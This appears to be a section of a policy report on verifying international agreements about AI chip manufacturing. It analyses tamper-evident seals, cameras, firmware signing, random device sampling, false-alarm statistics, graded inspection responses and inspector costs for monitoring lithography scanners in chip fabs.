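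If an enclosure only shows marks of tampering, the host could use a stolen key for months before an inspector saw them. Ideally, the device would also monitor itself. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) applies an idea similar to that of Tobisch and colleagues to the inside of a computer's case. Antennas measure how radio waves travel inside the case, and the system raises an alarm if someone opens it, inserts a probe or moves a cable. A camera could respond to such an alarm by erasing its key, as the IAEA's electronic seals do. The host could then no longer use the key to forge pictures, but a knock from a passing cart might also trigger the erasure and end the record until someone brought a new camera.

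Each device should generate its own private key. Nobody would then have to carry the key to the fab, and the theft of one key would compromise only one device. The inspectorate would record the matching public key before the device left its laboratory. The inspectorate would also need a key for approving firmware, the software built into the devices. That key would be far more valuable to a thief, who could use it to install false firmware in every camera. The inspectorate could divide it among five officials from different countries and require any three of them to approve an update.

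The host also has reason to check updates, since new firmware could make a certified camera record sound. Both sides should examine the source code, compile it separately and confirm that they get identical files. The camera could then accept only updates signed by both sides. Brotz suggests comparing a device's firmware with a reference copy of a version both sides trust, either in full or by its hash. The device would fail the check if even one bit differed. The inspectors should read the memory with their own equipment, because a camera with altered firmware could still report the correct hash.

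Faulty devices create another problem, because the fab's technicians aren't allowed to open them. MacArthur and colleagues suggest keeping spares sealed by both sides. A technician could then replace a faulty camera in view of another camera, without waiting for an inspector. The inspectorate would want to examine the faulty camera, but the host might not let a device that holds pictures leave the fab. MacArthur and colleagues recommend that equipment keep no sensitive information when it is switched off. A camera that stores pictures doesn't meet this rule, but it could store them on a removable card that stays in the fab when the rest of the camera goes to the laboratory.

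### Choosing devices at random

Random selection can avoid the dispute over who inspects a device last. In MacArthur and colleagues' proposed procedure, the host certifies several identical copies of a jointly designed device. The inspectors choose one to use and take at least one other home to examine thoroughly. They never open the device in use, so the host's certification remains valid. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* proposes much the same procedure for radiation detectors that the host has made.

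If the host has altered m of n devices and the inspectorate takes k away, the chance that it takes at least one altered device is

P = 1 − C(n − m, k) ÷ C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For 20 devices, of which the host has altered two and the inspectorate takes five,

P = 1 − 8,568 ÷ 15,504 ≈ 45 percent.

| Altered devices out of 20 | 5 taken | 10 taken | 15 taken |
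|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 45% | 76% | 95% |
| 5 | 81% | 98% | Over 99% |

These figures apply only if the laboratory recognizes every altered device it examines. If it recognized only 80 percent of them, the 45 percent chance would fall to about 37 percent.

Even a 45 percent chance of detection could deter a host, which also does not know where the remaining devices will go. If it altered two of the 20 cameras to get one onto a particular scanner, the chance that one would end up there and the inspectorate would take neither away is only about 7 percent. If the inspectorate also removed five cameras at random each year and replaced them with sound ones, it would have an 83 percent chance of finding at least one of the two within three years.

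The examinations would be cheap compared with stopping production. Five electronic seals at $3,000 each would cost $15,000, less than 15 minutes of scanner downtime would cost at the rate Neefs and colleagues cite. Guarding the devices between selection and installation might cost more. MacArthur and colleagues acknowledge that random selection could become cumbersome and that its practicalities are not well understood.

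The host can use the same method on devices from the inspectorate. If inspectors brought 25 cameras, the host could choose five to take apart and keep, while the inspectors installed the other 20 without leaving them alone with the host. But if two of the 25 contained a microphone, the host would have only a 37 percent chance of choosing at least one of them. MacArthur and colleagues say hosts require total confidence in certification, so sampling alone would probably not satisfy a chipmaker. The host could add its own safeguards, such as a limit on how much data each camera could send.

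Sampling is also a poor way to find a flaw in the design that both sides approved, because every copy would have the flaw and the device in the laboratory would still match the drawings.

### Could simpler electronics help?

Modern chips have billions of transistors, far too many for either side to check one by one. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes a device built around the 6502, a 1970s processor with about 4,200 transistors. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip and reconstructed its whole circuit. It also seems implausible that anyone in the 1970s added a secret switch to defeat an inspection nobody had yet thought of.

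The device was meant to confirm that a warhead was of the declared type without revealing its design. Kütt and Glaser connected a standard radiation detector to an Apple IIe, a home computer that uses the 6502, through two circuit boards of their own design. The computer counted 262,144 gamma rays, sorted them by energy into 256 channels, and combined the channels into 12 groups. A statistical test compared these groups with those from a reference object, and the inspector would see only whether the inspected object had passed.

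Kütt and Glaser tested their prototype on small laboratory sources. The reference object was radioactive cobalt, and the false object was the same cobalt with a weak cesium source added. In 150 measurements of each, the test clearly separated the two. At the radiation levels they expected in a real inspection, a measurement would take two to three minutes. The program was only about 4,000 bytes long. The prototype still had some newer parts, and an inspector would need to confirm that the old processor was genuine, perhaps with an X-ray microscope. Kütt and Glaser wrote that in 30 years of research, nobody had demonstrated a device of this kind that fully satisfied both sides.

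A seal's log would fit easily on such a computer. Even 45 openings a year would produce only 90 entries, or 720 bytes at eight bytes each. But a coarse black-and-white picture of 400 by 300 pixels takes up 120,000 bytes without compression, and the 6502 can directly address only 65,536 bytes of memory. Old electronics could therefore make seals easier to trust, but probably not cameras.

### Signatures that can be replaced

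Very simple devices might struggle to change their signature method, which they may have to do if someone finds a flaw in it. On December 5, 2026, the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had discovered flaws in the mathematics behind some of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models (Anthropic 2026). The companies say the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Their statement does not name the affected algorithms.

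If someone found a serious weakness in a camera's signature method, the host might be able to forge pictures without opening the housing or breaking a seal. Pictures the inspectorate already held would remain good evidence. So would pictures whose hashes it had received earlier, provided the hash function was still sound. Other pictures stored only in the fab would be much weaker evidence, because the host could alter them and sign them again.

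Three days before the statement, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) warned that the algorithms for checking firmware may be difficult or impossible to update once a device is in use. It called for equipment with enough processing power and memory for future methods, and for hardware replacement where necessary. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the agency stressed ease of replacement as much as strength. Even the new quantum-resistant standards might not stay secure for a scanner's working life. Otto also reports that separate research has left Anthropic somewhat less confident in the long-term security of two of them, although it has found no practical way to break them.

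The IAEA has been slow to replace its older cameras, so a fab camera designed in 2027 could still be in use in 2040. The inspectorate could have the camera sign every picture with two unrelated methods, so that a forger would have to break both. The inspectorate should also replace each method before it fails, because otherwise the host might forge the approval for an update and install its own firmware.

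If the method is built into a chip, staff would have to replace the chip or the whole device. At 40 seals a day, one team would need 157 working days to replace 20 electronic seals on every EUV scanner in service, not counting travel or the wait for each scanner's next scheduled stop.

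## How many false alarms would there be, and what would they cost to resolve?

A seal will sometimes raise an alarm even if nobody tampers with it. With electronic seals on 50 scanners, an inspectorate might have about 30 false alarms a year, and it could probably explain all but one or two of them without a visit. These numbers depend on assumed rates, because there appear to be no measurements from chip fabs, where no inspectorate has yet used seals or cameras in this way.

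Resolving the alarms would be fairly cheap if the scanners could keep running in the meantime. If they had to stop, the lost production would soon cost far more than the inspectors.

### Innocent causes

| Cause | What the inspectorate notices | What could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent repair without notice | An opening that nobody announced | Repair order, part numbers, pictures |
| Recording error | An opening that doesn't match the fab's log | Corrected log, staff badge records |
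| Accidental breakage | A cut or open loop | Pictures, intact seals nearby |
| Device fault | A warning or silence from one device | Battery and fault data, laboratory examination |
| Blocked view | Pictures of the side of a crate | A second camera, the seal's log |
| Power or network loss | Silence from several devices at once | Records stored in the devices, the fab's power data |

When a pump fails at 3 a.m., engineers may open the scanner before telling the inspectorate, which can cause a false alarm. Recording errors can also cause false alarms. For example, an engineer might enter 2:10 instead of 14:10, or pick the neighboring scanner from a menu. An agreement could prevent many of these alarms by giving the host an hour to report an urgent opening, and by having engineers scan a code on the panel instead of typing its number.

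Snagged fibers, dead batteries and parked crates usually affect one device at a time, so inspectors can often use the neighboring devices to work out what happened. A power or network failure is harder to resolve because it can stop every device in a bay from reporting.

### What inspectors have measured

The IAEA publishes the number of seals it verifies each year, but there appears to be no public count of how many are broken or inconclusive. The available figures mostly concern equipment failures. In 2014 the agency's cameras, electronic seals and unattended detectors exceeded its target of an average of 150 months between failures, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2014* (2015). That target equals 12 ÷ 150 = 0.08 failures per system a year, so fewer than 8 percent of these systems would fail in a typical year. These are whole systems with backup parts, so single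 components failed more often.

The IAEA's recent 99.9 percent figure measures availability and does not count false alarms. By 2018 the agency had a target of 99 percent availability. At the end of that year, 137 facilities were sending it 1,102 data streams, about half of them from electronic seals, which helped it spot failing devices early (IAEA 2019).

Laboratory tests give some idea of what breaks seals. Tanner, Undem and colleagues (2002), in *TID Environmental Performance Testing*, assessed seals for a Russian store of nuclear material at Mayak. They pulled on the seals' loops with 50 pounds of force and ran drop and vibration tests. Many wire-loop seals failed, mainly because of the grommet that held the wire. Three of the COBRA fiber-optic seals also failed, and electronic tags often failed when exposed to static discharges. These results can't be converted into a yearly rate for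 a fab, where most seals would hang undisturbed, but they suggest that an inspectorate should test how well a seal grips its wire and withstands static before ordering hundreds.

Inspectors make mistakes too. In 2014 the IAEA reviewed the results of about 230 of its verification activities and had no significant concerns about more than 90 percent of them. Some of the others may have involved recording errors, but the agency gives no breakdown. A fab and an inspectorate that together misrecorded only 1 percent of openings would probably be doing well.

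### A worked example

Suppose an inspectorate monitors 50 scanners with ten electronic seals on each. The number of openings comes from the upper part of the earlier estimate for EUV scanners, and the other rates are illustrative assumptions.

1. Engineers open each scanner 40 times a year, which makes 50 × 40 = 2,000 openings. If the host misdeclares 1 percent of them, there are 20 false alarms.
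2. If 2 percent of the 500 seals develop a fault each year, there are ten more, for a total of 30.
3. There is a 1 percent chance each year that the host commits one violation by secretly opening a sealed panel. If the seals detect 90 percent of such violations, the expected number of real alarms is 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 a year.

The share of alarms that are real is then

0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 30) ≈ 0.03 percent,

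or about one in 3,300.

Reviewers next compare each alarm with the camera's pictures. Suppose they find an innocent explanation for 95 percent of the false alarms, but also wrongly accept one for 10 percent of the real alarms. This leaves 30 × 0.05 = 1.5 false alarms and 0.009 × 0.9 = 0.0081 real ones a year. The share that are real rises to

0.0081 ÷ (0.0081 + 1.5) ≈ 0.5 percent,

or about one in 186.

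The next table changes one assumption at a time. The rows for 10 and 25 openings use the low and high estimates for immersion DUV scanners, and those for 15 and 45 use the low and high estimates for EUV scanners.

| Assumption | False alarms a year | Left after picture review | Share of those left that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 openings per scanner | 30 | 1.5 | 0.5% |
| 10 openings | 15 | 0.8 | 1.1% |
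| 15 openings | 17.5 | 0.9 | 0.9% |
| 25 openings | 22.5 | 1.1 | 0.7% |
| 45 openings | 32.5 | 1.6 | 0.5% |
| 40 openings, 8% of seals faulty | 60 | 3 | 0.3% |
| 40 openings, 5% misdeclared | 110 | 5.5 | 0.1% |

Careless record-keeping would cause more false alarms than frequent maintenance. Increasing the number of openings from 10 to 45 roughly doubles the number of false alarms, while increasing the share misdeclared from 1 percent to 5 percent nearly quadruples it. An inspectorate could therefore prevent many false alarms by helping fabs keep accurate logs.

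The chance of a violation is the most uncertain number, and it could change quickly. If other evidence suggested a 20 percent chance that the host would cheat that year, about 10 percent of the alarms left after the picture review would be real. Inspectors should therefore respond faster to the same alarm during a political crisis or after the host has placed suspicious orders for parts.

### When one fault disables both devices

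The picture review works this well only if the camera was recording when the seal raised its alarm. Suppose one in ten false alarms comes from something that also disables the camera, such as a power surge. Reviewers then have no pictures for three of the 30 alarms. They can explain 95 percent of the other 27, so 3 + 27 × 0.05 = 4.35 alarms remain unexplained, almost three times as many as before. Only about 0.2 percent of these are real.

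The example leaves out camera failures. If each scanner had one camera system and 8 percent of these systems failed in a year, there would be four more alarms. An intact seal could resolve most of these alarms by showing that the panel had stayed shut.

A host could also cause a shared failure on purpose. It might cut the power to a bay, open a panel and blame an electrical fault. Separate batteries would make this harder. The inspectorate could visit after every failure that affected both a seal and its camera, even if the host had a plausible explanation. In the example, this would add about three visits a year.

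### Missed violations and false alarms

If inspectors followed up every seal alarm with a visit, they would catch 90 percent of violations. Dismissing the alarms that camera pictures seem to explain reduces this to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent, but saves 28.5 visits a year. At a 1 percent yearly chance of a violation, inspectors would miss one more violation about every 1,100 years.

That looks like an excellent trade-off if the host's behavior stays the same. But a host that knew inspectors always accepted a certain kind of picture could stage one, and might be more tempted to cheat. Inspectors should therefore also visit after a few randomly chosen alarms that pictures appear to explain.

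Inspectors could have fewer alarms to review if they ignored small differences between the seal's record and the fab's log. Suppose that tolerating a 15-minute difference cuts the number of alarms caused by misdeclared openings from 20 to ten, but lowers the seals' detection rate from 90 to 80 percent because engineers can use the extra minutes for violations. After the picture review, one false alarm a year remains, and the share of alarms that are real rises from 0.5 to 0.7 percent even though the system misses more violations. An inspectorate should therefore not judge its rules only by the share of alarms that are real.

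### Hiding a violation among routine alarms

If false alarms occur independently and average 30 a year, the yearly total will typically differ from that average by about √30, or five or six. A host could add one or two alarms without making the total look unusual. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a review of ways to check rules on large AI systems, makes the general point that small violations may be hard to distinguish from statistical noise with methods based on sampling and approximation.

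Tampering is much harder to hide among false alarms when most alarms can be explained. If an average of 1.5 a year remain unexplained, five or more unexplained alarms would occur by chance in only about 2 percent of years. Inspectors could also compare fabs. A fab with ten of the 50 scanners should have about six false alarms a year before the picture review, so 14 would be a reason to look more closely. The cause might still be a bad batch of batteries or a careless maintenance crew rather than tampering.

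A reactor in Karachi shows how hard it can be to settle such suspicions. *Nuclear Proliferation Today* (Spector 1984) describes reports from September 1981 that US officials were investigating whether Pakistan had secretly removed spent fuel from the reactor, which was under IAEA inspection. The warning signs included frequent failures of surveillance equipment and problems accounting for the fuel. Pakistan had also begun making its own fuel at a plant the IAEA was not allowed to monitor, so inspectors no longer knew how much fuel was available for the reactor.

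In October 1981 the IAEA's director general told its board that the agency could not certify that Pakistan had not diverted nuclear material. Pakistan agreed to most of the extra monitoring equipment in November 1982, but the agency did not consider its checks adequate again until March 1983. Spector thought that if Pakistan had diverted any plutonium, it was probably enough for no more than one or two weapons, partly because the reactor had run only intermittently.

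The camera failures might have been innocent, and alone they would have been weak evidence. They became much more worrying once inspectors could no longer count the fuel. For the same reason, an unexplained opening in a fab should cause more concern if the inspectorate has also lost track of a module.

A host might cheat without causing an alarm. In the example, the host correctly declares 1,980 openings a year. It could remove or alter a part during any of them, and the seal's record would still match the log. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that a violator will try to get past whichever check is least likely to catch it, so the 90 percent detection rate for secret openings would offer little assurance if the inspectorate never examined declared ones.

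If reviewers examined a random 5 percent of the declared openings, or 99 a year, and always recognized a violation, they would have a 5 percent chance of catching a host that used one opening as cover. If the host needed ten openings to collect the parts it wanted, the chance would rise to 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. Reading tags at every module exchange would protect better against the loss of a large module, and reviewers could concentrate on the openings that gave access to the most valuable parts.

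### Graded responses

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest a series of checks for exported chips. The exporter or an auditor would first estimate a chip's location from how long it takes to answer trusted servers. An anomaly could then lead to a video inspection or a visit. An inspectorate for fabs could work in a similar way, with deadlines such as these:

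1. **Log query, same day.** The inspectorate asks for the repair order, the engineers' names and the numbers of any parts they replaced.
2. **Picture review, within two days.** A reviewer compares the pictures with the host's answer and checks other seals on the scanner.
3. **Guided video, within three days.** An engineer takes a camera to the panel and follows the reviewer's instructions, for example to show a tag from several angles.
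4. **Visit, within a week.** Inspectors examine the seal, read module tags and interview the engineers separately.
5. **Urgent visit, within two days of the alarm.** Inspectors skip the guided video if the alarm concerns the projection optics, if a seal and its camera failed together, or if a large module may have left the building.

For the first few steps, the host should keep the panel shut and leave the broken seal in place. If engineers have to open the panel again, they should photograph the seal and put it in a numbered bag.

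A video check is quick but easier to fake than a visit. Avellar and Grunewald warn that a host could stage the scene or use AI to generate the video. Inspectors can be deceived in person too. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly conspired to smuggle AI chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working copies of servers, with makers' labels and serial-number stickers, to replace equipment that had already left. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. A working copy of a scanner would be far harder to make, but a stored module could be replaced with an empty housing that has the right label. Inspectors should therefore check tags and, where possible, confirm that a module works.

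The host may also delay the visit. Carnegie Endowment (2013) cited an IAEA report that several states had delayed inspectors' access to nuclear sites or limited their work there. Euronews (2021) reported that after the 2021 attack on Iran's Karaj workshop, Iran let the IAEA service its equipment at other sites but not at the workshop, citing security and judicial investigations. An accident in a fab might also lead to a police or safety investigation. The agreement should require the host to admit inspectors during such an investigation, or at least to preserve the seal, the camera and its storage card under a joint seal.

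Some alarms will remain unexplained even after a visit. The IAEA has long faced a similar problem when it cannot complete its planned checks, and FDD (2017), a Washington think tank, notes that missing an inspection goal is not in itself evidence that a state has diverted nuclear material. A fab inspectorate could likewise record an alarm as unresolved, recount the important modules and watch that scanner more closely.

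A much harsher response would be to stop the machine. For AI chips, the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires the owner to power off hardware if the available methods cannot provide enough assurance about its use. Inspectors or other approved methods then confirm that it stays off. Applying this rule to scanners after every unexplained alarm would punish many innocent hosts. Stopping a scanner would make more sense if the host refused access or inspectors found important parts missing.

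An inspectorate could make many alarms less urgent by monitoring a fab's exits. Scher and Thiergart describe jointly monitored portals for data centers, based on an arrangement in START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. They think such monitoring could be ready in less than two years. If a large module could leave a fab only through two monitored doors, and the record showed that none had, inspectors would have more time to investigate an open panel. They would still need to consider whether someone had altered the scanner or removed small parts.

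### Inspectors' time

In 2014 the IAEA spent €124.4 million from its regular budget on safeguards and 12,734 days on verification in the field, including travel and rest. That is about €9,800 per field day. The figure is high because it includes headquarters staff, laboratories, equipment and other costs, so it gives a rough idea of the full cost of a visit. In 2023 each verification took an average of 4.6 field days.

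An urgent visit to a fab might take two inspectors five days each, including travel, or ten field days in total. At the 2014 rate, it would cost about €98,000. The work in the example would then be:

| Response | Cases a year | Staff days | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log query and picture review, one day each | 30 | 30 | Included in the rate for visits |
| Visits after picture review | 1.5 | 15 | €147,000 |
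| Visits if inspectors had no cameras | 30 | 300 | €2.9 million |

The cameras would need maintenance. In 2014 the IAEA spent 361 days in the field installing, replacing and maintaining its 1,354 cameras, or a little over a quarter of a day per camera. At that rate, 100 cameras on the 50 scanners would need about 27 days a year, costing perhaps €260,000. Even after this cost, the cameras would save over €2 million a year compared with visiting after every alarm. They would save less if restrictions to protect trade secrets made the pictures hard to interpret.

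Only one in 186 visits would uncover a violation, so the inspectorate would spend about €18 million on visits for each violation found. Stopping one scanner for ten and a half days would cost its owner roughly the same, at the €72,000 an hour that Neefs and colleagues cite. Spending €18 million seems worthwhile to detect the theft of a set of projection optics, but perhaps not to find out who opened a cabinet for ten minutes.

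### Lost production

The cost to the fab depends mainly on whether a scanner has to wait. The next table uses the same €72,000 an hour.

| Rule | Scanner-hours lost a year | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Scanners keep running during an inquiry | 0 | €0 |
| A scanner waits two hours after each of the 30 alarms | 60 | €4.3 million |
| A scanner waits two days after each of the 1.5 alarms left | 72 | €5.2 million |
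| A scanner waits two days after each of the 30 alarms | 1,440 | €104 million |
| Engineers wait four hours for an inspector before each of the 2,000 openings | 8,000 | €576 million |

The last figure is probably too high, because the host could arrange for inspectors to attend planned work. It is still a good reason for an agreement not to require an inspector at every opening. If the agreement allows production, letting a scanner run during an inquiry should do little harm, because printing more wafers would not usually destroy evidence of who opened a panel. The inspectorate could put a temporary seal on the panel and wait for the next scheduled stop before asking to look inside.

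If a seal on an idle scanner's wafer entrance breaks, the host might be using the machine to make forbidden chips. Inspectors could insist that the scanner stay off until they arrive, because there should be no lawful production to interrupt.

### Would resident inspectors cost less?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections as ready to use, but notes that they take a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors living near a fab could respond much faster than a team that had to fly in, but stationing them there would require more staff.

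A year has 8,760 hours, and one person works perhaps 1,700 of them. A fab would therefore need at least five inspectors, or more safely six, to keep one on duty at all times. In 2014 the IAEA's regular budget for staff was about €126,000 per regular employee in its safeguards department. Doubling this to cover housing, training and support gives about €250,000 a year per inspector, or €1.5 million for a team of six.

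If the 50 scanners were in five fabs, the inspectorate would need 30 resident inspectors, at a cost of €7.5 million. That is a large team by nuclear standards. The IAEA regularly sends a core group of about 275 inspectors to more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, or about one for every five sites.

The larger resident teams can still be worthwhile if they prevent about 104 hours of downtime a year, or roughly two hours per scanner, which would cover their cost. They would easily save more than that if the agreement required inspectors to be present for many repairs. But if scanners could keep running during inquiries, the teams would have little to do at night, and two inspectors on call near each fab would be a better choice, at about €2.5 million a year for all five fabs. These inspectors could attend planned work on the projection optics, examine broken seals within hours and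 carry out the random checks. The inspectorate should rotate them regularly so that they don't become too close to the fab's staff.

An inspectorate with a tight budget might leave scanners idle, because it pays for the inspectors while the fab's owner pays for lost production. Hosts could instead pay for the resident inspectors through a common fund, so that no host could cut off the money for its own inspections.
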